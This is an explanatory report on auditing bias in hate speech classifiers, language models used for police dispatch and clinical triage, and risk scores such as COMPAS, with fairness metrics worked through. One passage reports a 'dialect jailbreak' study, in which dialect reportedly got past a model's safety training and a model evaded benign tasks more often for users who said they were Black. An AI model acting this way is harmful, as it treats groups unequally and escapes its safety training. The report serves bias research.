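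Machine-written texts may also be easier to judge than real posts. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, report an average F1 of 0.92 for existing moderation models on machine-written test cases. On ten combined datasets labelled by people, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.74. But some of the human labels look wrong. One post labelled "unsafe" says only that someone ate yellow snow as a child, and both systems were marked wrong for calling it safe.

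### Weaker detection outside English

The audits by Hartmann and colleagues and by Fasching and Lelkes covered only English, the language with the most training data and the best tools. FRA's German and Italian classifiers performed considerably worse than its English ones. In German, the classifier based on a language model flagged nearly every sentence that mentioned refugees, harmless or not. The one based on word embeddings flagged about a fifth of the harmless sentences about refugees and missed half of the offensive ones. In Italian, the classifiers flagged an average of 66% to 85% of harmless sentences about Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. The Italian language-model classifier gave a call to kill all Africans a probability of being offensive close to 100%, but gave the same call about Europeans a probability close to zero.

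Grammatical gender adds a kind of error that an English test cannot detect. FRA's word-counting classifiers had nearly equal false positive rates for feminine and masculine identity terms. The classifiers that used word embeddings had higher rates for masculine terms (26% compared with 17% in German, and 63% compared with 55% in Italian), while those that used a language model had higher rates for feminine terms (17% compared with 14% in German, and 40% compared with 27% in Italian). Since each language's three classifiers were trained on the same posts, the bias probably came from the ready-made embeddings and language models.

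FRA's classifiers differ in the sources of their posts as well as in language. The Italian posts, for example, came from an Amnesty International project on the treatment of women and LGBT people. Anyone building a classifier in a language with few labelled datasets faces the same problem, because they have to use whatever posts someone has already collected, for whatever purpose.

Newer models still struggle in languages with little training data. Becker and colleagues cite a version of HateCheck for such languages in Southeast Asia, in which systems kept failing on slang and implicit hatred. They also cite research in which multilingual language models given only instructions often did worse on real posts than smaller models trained for the task. Communities that post in these languages may have to rely mainly on users to report abuse.

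### What outsiders cannot see

Shukla and colleagues looked at the 43 largest platforms that host users' posts and found only two, Reddit and Twitch, where they could test advanced moderation tools without exposing the public to hateful messages. But Twitch repeatedly banned their test accounts, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. Some messages reached neither the chat nor the list of blocked messages. The researchers suspect an earlier, undocumented filter removed them, since most contained particular slurs.

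Testing a commercial service does not show how a platform uses it. The platform chooses the threshold for acting on a post, and may delete the post, hide it from children, stop recommending it or send it to a moderator. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose basic information such as which model they used, when they updated it or exactly how they defined hate speech. An audit can therefore go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

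Platforms' own statistics don't show how much hate speech they miss. FRA reports that, of the hate speech Facebook acted on, it found 38% before any user reported it in early 2018 and 96% in early 2022. But if Facebook removed 100 posts, 96 of which it had found itself, the figure would be 96% whether it had missed ten other hateful posts or 10,000. The figure also doesn't show how many of the removed posts were harmless.

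To estimate how often posts are wrongly flagged and how often hatred is missed, researchers would need a random sample of all posts, including those the platform removed, with each post's score and the action taken. They would also need people who know the language and the community to judge the posts. EU law gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that this right does not cover data from companies such as Jigsaw that only supply the moderation tools.

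## Prejudice that language models bring with them

Crime prediction tools, clinical risk tools and most hate speech classifiers learn one task from records of that task. A general-purpose language model can sort emergency calls or rank patients without any training on records from the police force or hospital that uses it. Its prejudices come from its earlier training text, most of which has nothing to do with policing or medicine, so the police force or hospital may have no labels of its own to correct.

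### From internet text to police work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. If the text often mentions a group alongside crime, the model learns that association. Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which discourages openly prejudiced replies. The user supplies a *prompt* that describes the task in ordinary words and includes the case to judge.

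Both stages of training can put speakers of African American English (AAE) at a disadvantage. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) notes that filters meant to keep harmful text out of training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found AAE in as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites a study in which reward models, which stand in for human raters in the second stage, often scored AAE texts lower.

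Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, including summarising intelligence, drafting witness statements and filling in risk assessment forms from interview transcripts. They expect most tools to use commercial general-purpose models, and say *fine-tuning* (further training on examples of the task) is rare in policing. In the United States, some emergency call centres already use AI to sort non-urgent calls. Staff shortages are one likely reason, since a survey of 774 centres found a quarter of dispatch jobs vacant between 2019 and 2022.

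### Changing one detail

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they rely on swap tests, like those for hate speech classifiers. If the answers are numbers, such as levels of urgency, the shift is

Δ = y₁ − y₀

where y₀ is the answer to the original case and y₁ the answer to the altered one. The average of Δ over many cases shows whether the change tends to raise or lower the answers. The average of |Δ|, the size of each shift regardless of direction, shows how much the answers move. If one case moves up a level and another moves down a level, the average shift is 0 but the average size is 1.

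In some swap tests, researchers state the group outright ("the patient is a Black woman"), while in others they only imply it, for instance through a name or a dialect. Implied identity is probably closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot their race but always write in some dialect.

A swap test detects only a direct response to the detail that is swapped. The care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race input, so it would have passed a swap test on race despite its bias.

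### Eleven models sort emergency calls

For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues wrote transcripts of 15 imaginary emergency calls in English and Mandarin, each in two versions. In five calls, one version mentioned a person's Islamic dress or Muslim name and the other gave no sign of religion. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other did not mention race. In the last five, one version involved a woman and the other a man.

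Guey and colleagues had eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, give each call a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response), and instructed them to judge only the incident. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model and language, varying the caller's opening and closing words, which produced 19,800 answers. The table shows the average size of the shift, in priority levels.

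| Detail changed | English | Mandarin | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The shifts were very uneven. In the six calls about violence in progress, where the models chose level 4 almost regardless of who was involved, they averaged 0.015 levels. In the other nine calls, which left the right priority unclear, they averaged 0.207, about as if one call in five had moved by one level. All 34 shifts of at least half a level came from these ambiguous calls.

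The direction of the shift also varied. When a man left a backpack behind at a subway station, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority if he appeared to be Muslim, and the average rose by 0.385. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, appearing to be Muslim lowered the average by 0.233. Claude's rating fell by 1.67 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin. Women who called about being followed home at night got a higher priority than men, by 0.267 in English and 0.368 in Mandarin.

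In a similar call, describing the follower as a Black man *lowered* the priority by 0.220 in English. Guey and colleagues suggest that training against open prejudice may have overcorrected, but their data can't confirm this. They cite research that found the opposite racial bias in human dispatchers. A lower priority might spare an innocent man an encounter with armed police, but it would also make a frightened caller wait longer for help.

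### Patients who differ only in a label

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a swap test of medical decisions in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that 31 of the 32 versions named an identity.

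According to UCSF's summary, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

These effects differed greatly in size. An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 synthetic cases in 24 versions. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. By contrast, only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, the largest of about 3%.

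A follow-up by some of the same researchers found effects in the opposite direction. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 synthetic cases of dizziness, each written in one version without a patient identity and 33 versions with different identities. Each model answered five questions about every version ten times, for 2,040,000 answers in total. The models recommended mental health referrals less often for homeless patients, by 7.7 percentage points, and for Black transgender women, by 12.2 points, but recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients. The gaps shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information.

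Too many referrals could lead doctors to treat a physical illness as a mental one, and too few could leave a patient's anxiety untreated. A correction that always made models less likely to refer homeless patients would have helped in the first study and done harm in the second.

Results also vary between models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, used real hospital records to test seven models, most of them with and without instructions to reason step by step. They tested each patient's record with every combination of race and sex. Race had a significant effect in seven of the 11 set-ups and sex in four, while three set-ups showed neither effect. Reasoning step by step removed both effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, but in GPT-4o mini it removed only the effect of sex.

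*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real emergency visits by children, adding one detail at a time, such as race, insurance or how crowded the department was. Neither larger size nor medical training consistently reduced the share of answers that changed. The steadiest model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned on more than 117,000 triage examples. It changed 5.27% of its answers, compared with 16.02% before fine-tuning.

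Fine-tuning may have taught the model to rely on symptoms. But nurses assigned the urgency levels in the fine-tuning examples, and Aljohani and colleagues cite studies that found racial and other disparities in such ratings. If nurses underestimate the urgency of certain symptoms that are more common in one group, a model can learn to underestimate them too. It could still pass a swap test, because changing the patient's race leaves the symptoms the same.

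### Would any rewording have done the same?

Language models can change their answers after trivial edits, which makes many swap tests hard to interpret. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. They then paraphrased one sentence of each question without changing the gender, and the model changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

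Yang and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. They compared these effects with those of paraphrases that changed about as many words, and only five of 120 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

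*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic phrase to 150 exam questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) from six models. The baseline was the same questions with no added phrase, so some answers may have changed because of the extra words rather than their demographic content.

Equal rates of change do not rule out bias, however. In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 cases, first with neutral rewording and then with the patient's sex changed from male to female.

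| Change in the answer | Neutral rewording | Male to female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From non-urgent to urgent | 70 | 20 |
| From urgent to non-urgent | 70 | 120 |
| Total changed | 140 | 140 |
| Net change in urgent answers | 0 | −100 |

The model changes 140 answers in both cases, but only the change of sex causes patients to lose urgent care. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the direction of changes and small shifts in the model's probabilities, neither of which a count of changed answers captures.

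Their criticism weakens some of the results on emergency calls. Guey and colleagues gave both versions of a call the same opening and closing words, but did not test a neutral edit to the suspect's description. Such an edit would probably matter more in an ambiguous call, so some of the average shift of 0.207 may be general instability. Instability is less able to explain the result for the backpack call, where nine of 11 models moved in the same direction. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the contrast between high- and low-income patients is also fairly convincing, because those two labels change the text in much the same way.

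A general sensitivity to wording can be unfair. MIT News describes an experiment in which researchers altered patients' messages in nine ways, for example by adding typos or gender-neutral pronouns. Four models suggested managing the problem at home 7% to 9% more often for every type of alteration. The similar results suggest that the models were responding to unusual text, not to gender in particular. But patients who make many typing errors, perhaps because English is their second language, would still get worse advice.

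### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known test of implied identity is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They gave five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English (AAE) and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, then asked about the people who wrote them. The models associated the AAE writers with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. In one test, a model had to choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty for the person who wrote a tweet.

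When the prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, the same models gave comparatively positive descriptions. The gap between overt and covert bias was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have suppressed openly racist answers without removing the associations behind them. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in text that models wrote in AAE, which contained stereotypes about Black people's upbringing but had a very positive tone.

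Harvey and colleagues object that the paired tweets differed in more than dialect. Online workers wrote the standard versions and were told to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons. Some also removed swear words, although they had been told to keep most of them. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swear words than its standard version. A model might therefore have judged an author harshly for swearing or writing informally.

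This makes the size of the dialect effect uncertain, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. Most pairs matched in their number of swear words, although many probably differed in formality. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing AAE tweets with equally informal tweets by other users, or using software that changes a sentence's grammar according to rules linguists have documented.

Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, on ordinary customer questions in different dialects. When they asked in standard English whether a jacket was machine washable, Rufus gave the care instructions. When they asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets. Rufus gave worse answers overall to questions in less prestigious dialects, and typos widened the gap. The stakes are much lower than in a criminal trial, but people actually use the chatbot for this task.

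Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity by asking two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean, while others gave no identity but phrased the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singaporean English. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white, usually because it did something like asking for the full prompt rather than refusing outright.

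Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypassed the model's safety training. Gemma evaded the task 630 times in about 2,200 attempts when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the reduction therefore came from leaving out the user's identity, and AAE made little difference. The researchers also represented each dialect with a single sentence, written with help from a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how Gemma treats real speakers.

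### When a different answer is justified

A changed answer does not always show prejudice. Pregnancy can explain a woman's abdominal pain but not a man's, so a model that ignored sex would give worse advice. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures how sensitive a model is to a trait, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

A trait is medically relevant if it changes the likely diagnosis or the treatment that would work, given everything else known about the patient. By that standard, some of the shifts Omar and colleagues found are defensible. Several models recommended hospital admission more often for homeless patients, and a doctor might reasonably admit someone with pneumonia who has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to defend giving a scan to a rich patient but not to a poor one with the same symptoms.

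Race is more difficult because it can add information about risk that the rest of a record lacks. The breast cancer model that Kerlikowske and colleagues studied would fail a swap test on race, yet it underestimated Black women's risk when race was left out. Its developers had estimated the effect of race from patients' outcomes and could check it, but when a language model gives a Black patient a higher urgency rating, nobody knows whether it is using a medical fact or a stereotype.

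One way round this difficulty is to tell the model which facts to ignore, so that any shift in its answers is at least a failure to follow instructions. Aljohani and colleagues did this, and every model still changed some answers. UCSF reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Such instructions can also exclude relevant facts. Aljohani and colleagues told the models to ignore previous hospital stays, although a nurse might reasonably worry about a child who had been in hospital for a related problem within the past month.

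### From test cases to real decisions

Most of these tests use short, invented cases with a fixed set of answers. Real medical records usually contain more detail, which should reduce the shifts if the dizziness results hold more widely. The shifts may be larger in emergency calls, because callers are often confused and the dispatcher has to decide quickly. Guey and colleagues cite figures showing that 46% of real police calls under this priority system get the level that the models gave to violence in progress. Many of the remaining calls could be ambiguous enough for a suspect's appearance to affect the priority level.

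Test cases also tend to make identity more prominent than real records do. A single added line such as "housing: unstable" may influence a model more than the same fact in a ten-page record. But a real record can also reveal a patient's group through their name, address, language and past treatment, and a test that changes one phrase leaves those other clues in place.

The tests also do not measure what happens after the model answers. A dispatcher or doctor may overrule it, and Guey and colleagues did not test human dispatchers on the same calls, so it is unclear whether using a model would make decisions more or less fair overall. Mount Sinai describes its researchers' results as only a snapshot, because developers often replace their models.

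Guey and colleagues propose that agencies test each model on local scenarios before buying it. A police force could go further and test the model on a sample of its own past calls. It could make two copies of each call, one with the suspect's group changed and one with a neutral rewording. Experienced dispatchers could rate the originals without seeing the model's answers. The force would then know how often changing the group changed the model's priority, in which direction, and whether it made the answer worse. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model.

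## Measures of bias and why they conflict

Unlike swap tests, most measures of bias compare results for whole groups. The same system can look fair by one measure and biased by another. A dispute over a score that US courts use exposed this conflict in 2016, and researchers soon proved that the conflict is usually unavoidable.

### Three measures and three complaints

Let S be the score, t the threshold and Y the label, which is 1 if the event is on record and 0 otherwise. P(X | Z) is the share of cases with Z that also have X. The definitions below follow *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

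- *Equal selection rates* require P(S > t) to be the same in every group. The complaint behind this measure is "you flag more of us than of them".
- *Equal error rates* require every group to have the same false positive rate, P(S > t | Y = 0), and the same false negative rate, P(S ≤ t | Y = 1). The complaint is "you flag more of our innocent people than of theirs".
- *Calibration* requires P(Y = 1 | S = s) to be the same in every group, for every score s. The complaint is "my score of 7 doesn't mean the same as their score of 7".

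People often check calibration more simply by comparing groups' *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs, P(Y = 1 | S > t). But PPV can differ between groups even when every score is calibrated. If most flagged people in Group A score 9 and most in Group B score 6, a flag will be right more often in Group A.

Selection rates do not depend on the actual outcome, Y. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can suit jobs or university places but are hard to justify in crime prediction, where they would require flagging the same share of two groups even if one reoffended more.

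### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) called it biased against Black people and described two people arrested for thefts of about $80 each. A Black 18-year-old woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours scored 8, while a white 41-year-old man who had served five years for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later, the man was in prison for another theft and the woman had no new charges.

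Two cases are weak evidence, but the reporters, from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, had obtained scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The counts in this table come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the event.

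| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. Some critics also objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a threshold of 7.

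Both sides had their figures broadly right. ProPublica had identified a real burden on Black defendants who were not arrested again. Northpointe was right that judges had no reason to trust a flag less for one group than for the other. Low scores, by contrast, were slightly too favourable to Black defendants. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 29% of white defendants.

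ProPublica's dataset was also built with a mistake that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it inflates the PPV, so correcting it affects ProPublica's main finding less than the exact figures that support Northpointe's.

### Why the error rates had to differ

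Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people, with these quantities:

- p is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of events that the system flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate.
- PPV is the share of flags that are right.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

The system correctly flags N × p × TPR people. Since correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, the number of wrong flags is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the N × (1 − p) people without the event gives

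FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and PPV and TPR are both 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the event | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
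| People without the event | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The system is four times as likely to flag a person without the event in Group A as in Group B, although in both groups it catches the same share of events and its flags are correct equally often.

Equalising the false positive rates without improving the predictions always makes something else worse. To lower Group A's rate to 7.5% with the same PPV, the system would catch only 17.5% of the group's events instead of 70%. Alternatively, it could raise Group B's rate to 30% by wrongly flagging another 180 people in that group. Only 37% of the flags in Group B would then be correct, and nobody in Group A would be better off.

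For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants while keeping PPV equal would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. Letting PPV differ a little between the groups allows much better combinations of error rates, and Chouldechova considers this the best option in at least some cases.

The choice of measure matters because errors can affect people's sentences. Suppose being flagged as higher risk adds 12 months to a sentence. At ProPublica's error rates, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants (12 × the difference in false positive rates). Among those with a new arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.4 months more.

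### The theorem without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Among people in each group with a score of v, a share v have the event. This is a stricter form of calibration.
- People without the event have the same average score in both groups.
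- People with the event have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people without the event, and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the event then scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, even a useless score that gives everyone the same number can meet the conditions.

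Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions even approximately only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to judges and doctors who estimate risk without software.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up. Calibration is hard to give up when a person will read the score. If a judge knows that a score of 7 means more danger in one racial group than in another, the judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Error rates matter more when a flag automatically brings a penalty.

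### When the records are wrong

Both results use base rates from the records. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 20% commit one offence each, but police record half of the offences in Group A and a quarter of those in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who offend | 200 | 200 |
| Offenders on record | 100 | 50 |
| Base rate in the records | 10% | 5% |

A score calibrated to these records rates Group A as twice as risky as Group B. A tool that predicted the records perfectly would flag 100 people in Group A and 50 in Group B. Measured against the records, it would make no errors and would meet the theorem's condition of perfect prediction. But it would miss 50% of the actual offenders in Group A and 75% of those in Group B. The only sign of this problem would be the selection rates of 10% and 5%, which would be the same if Group A really did offend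 twice as often.

Common definitions of bias rely on labels that may themselves be biased. For instance, *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) calls a system biased if a fairness measure shows a disparity between its predictions and the "ground-truth label". In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to a label no matter how biased the label became.

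When labels are biased, the measured gap in accuracy between groups can shrink while the true gap grows, which makes a system look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". Its experiments tested software that outlines objects in pictures. They used deliberately corrupted labels, so the correct outlines were known and the true gap could be calculated. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

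*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels for a disadvantaged group harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation did. The experiments changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, as happens when a hospital misses a diagnosis. Collecting more examples from the group, a common response to bias, addresses under-representation, which was the less harmful problem in these experiments.

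### Measuring the target independently

The most direct solution is to check predictions against something other than the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests. This is sometimes impossible or unethical. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that finding the true outcomes could require releasing people whom a court considers dangerous or leaving sick patients untreated.

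For some crimes, researchers can use victim surveys to account for offences not reported to police. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) combined US police records of sex offences, robberies and assaults with a national victim survey. Including unreported crimes significantly lowered the estimated chance that an offence leads to an arrest. But victim surveys don't cover drug possession. They also don't show whether a particular defendant reoffended, so researchers can't use them to check a score like COMPAS directly.

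In health care, testing a sample of patients is possible but expensive, so *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small set of patients whose condition is known with a larger set of unlabeled records. Using the small set alone gives less precise estimates and can miss differences between groups.

Existing test records can also help correct for unequal diagnosis. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many diseases get steadily worse. If doctors usually diagnose one group at a late stage, many of its members must have had the disease earlier without knowing. The method estimates the probability that each undiagnosed patient would have a diagnosis if doctors tested their group as often as the best-monitored one.

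In British records of chronic kidney disease, patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of having a urine test within six months. An ordinary model therefore underestimated the disease in patients without diabetes, who had 155 cases for every 100 it predicted. The correction reduced this to 101. Some of these cases were estimated, so a simulation with known disease rates provides better evidence. In the simulation, the correction reduced the ratio from 134 cases per 100 predicted to 102.

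The method assumes that doctors test late-stage patients equally often in every group, because severe symptoms are hard to miss. That may be reasonable for diabetes, but less so for race or poverty if some very ill people can't get to a clinic.

### Putting bounds on what nobody saw

Researchers can calculate how wrong their conclusions might be even when nobody can measure the target. For COMPAS, the target is a new offence, but the label records only new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so the label probably misses many reoffenders.

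Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked what would follow if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but the police had caught fewer of them. That would mean about 295 more white reoffenders, or 12% of the white defendants. Nobody knows who they were, so COMPAS could have flagged all of them, none of them or any number in between. Applying the paper's formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these ranges:

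| | Black, from records | White, from records | White, with 295 unseen reoffenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

The gaps that ProPublica reported would remain whatever scores the 295 had, but Northpointe's defence is much more sensitive to those scores. Flags would be equally reliable for both groups only if COMPAS had flagged about 33 of the 295. If it had flagged 52% of them, the rate for white reoffenders on record, the PPV would be 77% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, so COMPAS would have been harsher on Black people by Northpointe's own measure.

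This is a thought experiment, since nobody knows whether the groups reoffended equally. It also assumes that police caught every Black reoffender and arrested no innocent people, which Fogliato and colleagues call implausible simplifications. They cite limited evidence that unequal enforcement matters little for violent crime, and stronger evidence that it matters for drug crime. The bounds are therefore more relevant to COMPAS's general score than to its violence score.

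Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of calculation and applied it to 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. All 14 had at least one of three problems: labels that stood in for the real target, people missing from the data, or outcomes affected by the decision-maker's own policies. In one income dataset, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, a classifier trained to have equal error rates across groups could, in the worst case, have the largest possible gap between them.

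Equal selection rates were the most robust measure in these tests, and measures based on predictive value were the least robust. That is a weak reason to prefer equal selection rates, because they are robust to bad labels by not using labels at all, which means they also can't show whether a hospital chose the right patients. Worst-case bounds can also be too pessimistic, since local knowledge may rule out the extremes. *The Fragility of Fairness* recommends starting with few assumptions and adding more, so that readers can see which ones produce the conclusion.

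### Tests that do without the target

A swap test needs no label. *Counterfactual fairness* is a related but more demanding measure. It requires a person's prediction to stay the same if they had belonged to another group and everything that followed from this had changed too. For example, if a Black defendant had been white, they might have grown up elsewhere, with fewer police stops. Nobody can observe that alternative life, so *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates upper and lower limits from ordinary data instead of a single answer.

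*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a score predicts a reasonable proxy for its target better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. The test rescales the score to fit each outcome, then compares the average errors. It did not show that COMPAS predicted new arrests better than it predicted being Black or being under 25, though the result for race narrowly missed statistical significance. Failing the test is inconclusive, because a larger sample might have produced a pass.

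The age result is also hard to interpret because less common outcomes are easier to predict with a small average error. If 20% of defendants are under 25, a useless score that gave everyone a 20% chance of being under 25 would have an average squared error of 0.16. For new arrests, which have a base rate of 45%, a score that gave everyone a 45% chance would have an error of about 0.25. Rescaling does not remove this advantage. The comparison with race is fairer, since about half of the defendants were Black. Even if COMPAS clearly passed this test, that would show only that it predicts arrests, which may be a poor measure of crime.

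### What is feasible in each field

| | Crime prediction | Clinical risk tools | Hate speech detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent measure | Victim surveys, for some crimes | Tests on a sample of patients | None, only better-informed judges |
| Bounds on unseen error | Feasible, but often wide | Feasible, and test records can narrow them | Difficult, because people dispute what counts as an error |
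| Swap test | Little use for crime maps | Useful if the model uses race or free text | Easy and cheap |

In policing, bounds are often the most realistic option, but studies still tend to treat records as the truth, as Semsar and colleagues did in Baltimore. A swap test is of little use for a crime map, which has no racial detail to change.

Researchers have the best chance of finding the truth in health care, at least for illnesses with a reliable test. In moderation, developers can easily run swap tests, but they can check labels only against other people's judgements.

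### Missing data on race and religion

All these methods need some information about groups. A court can't calculate separate bounds for defendants whose group it doesn't know. A swap test can use invented cases, but its designers must know which names or dialects suggest which group. They also need data on real users to find out how many people an error affects.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that auditors may be unable to tell who gained or lost from a change to the system when some people's race or sex is missing from the data. These people may also come disproportionately from one group. Religion is often harder to study than race, because the US census doesn't ask about it and platforms seldom know their users' religion.

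Auditors sometimes guess race from surnames and addresses. US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators have used such guesses to look for discrimination. Suppose a system flags 30% of Black people and 10% of white people. If 75% of the people an auditor classifies as Black are actually Black, and 5% of those classified as white are too, the measured rates will be 25% and 11%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

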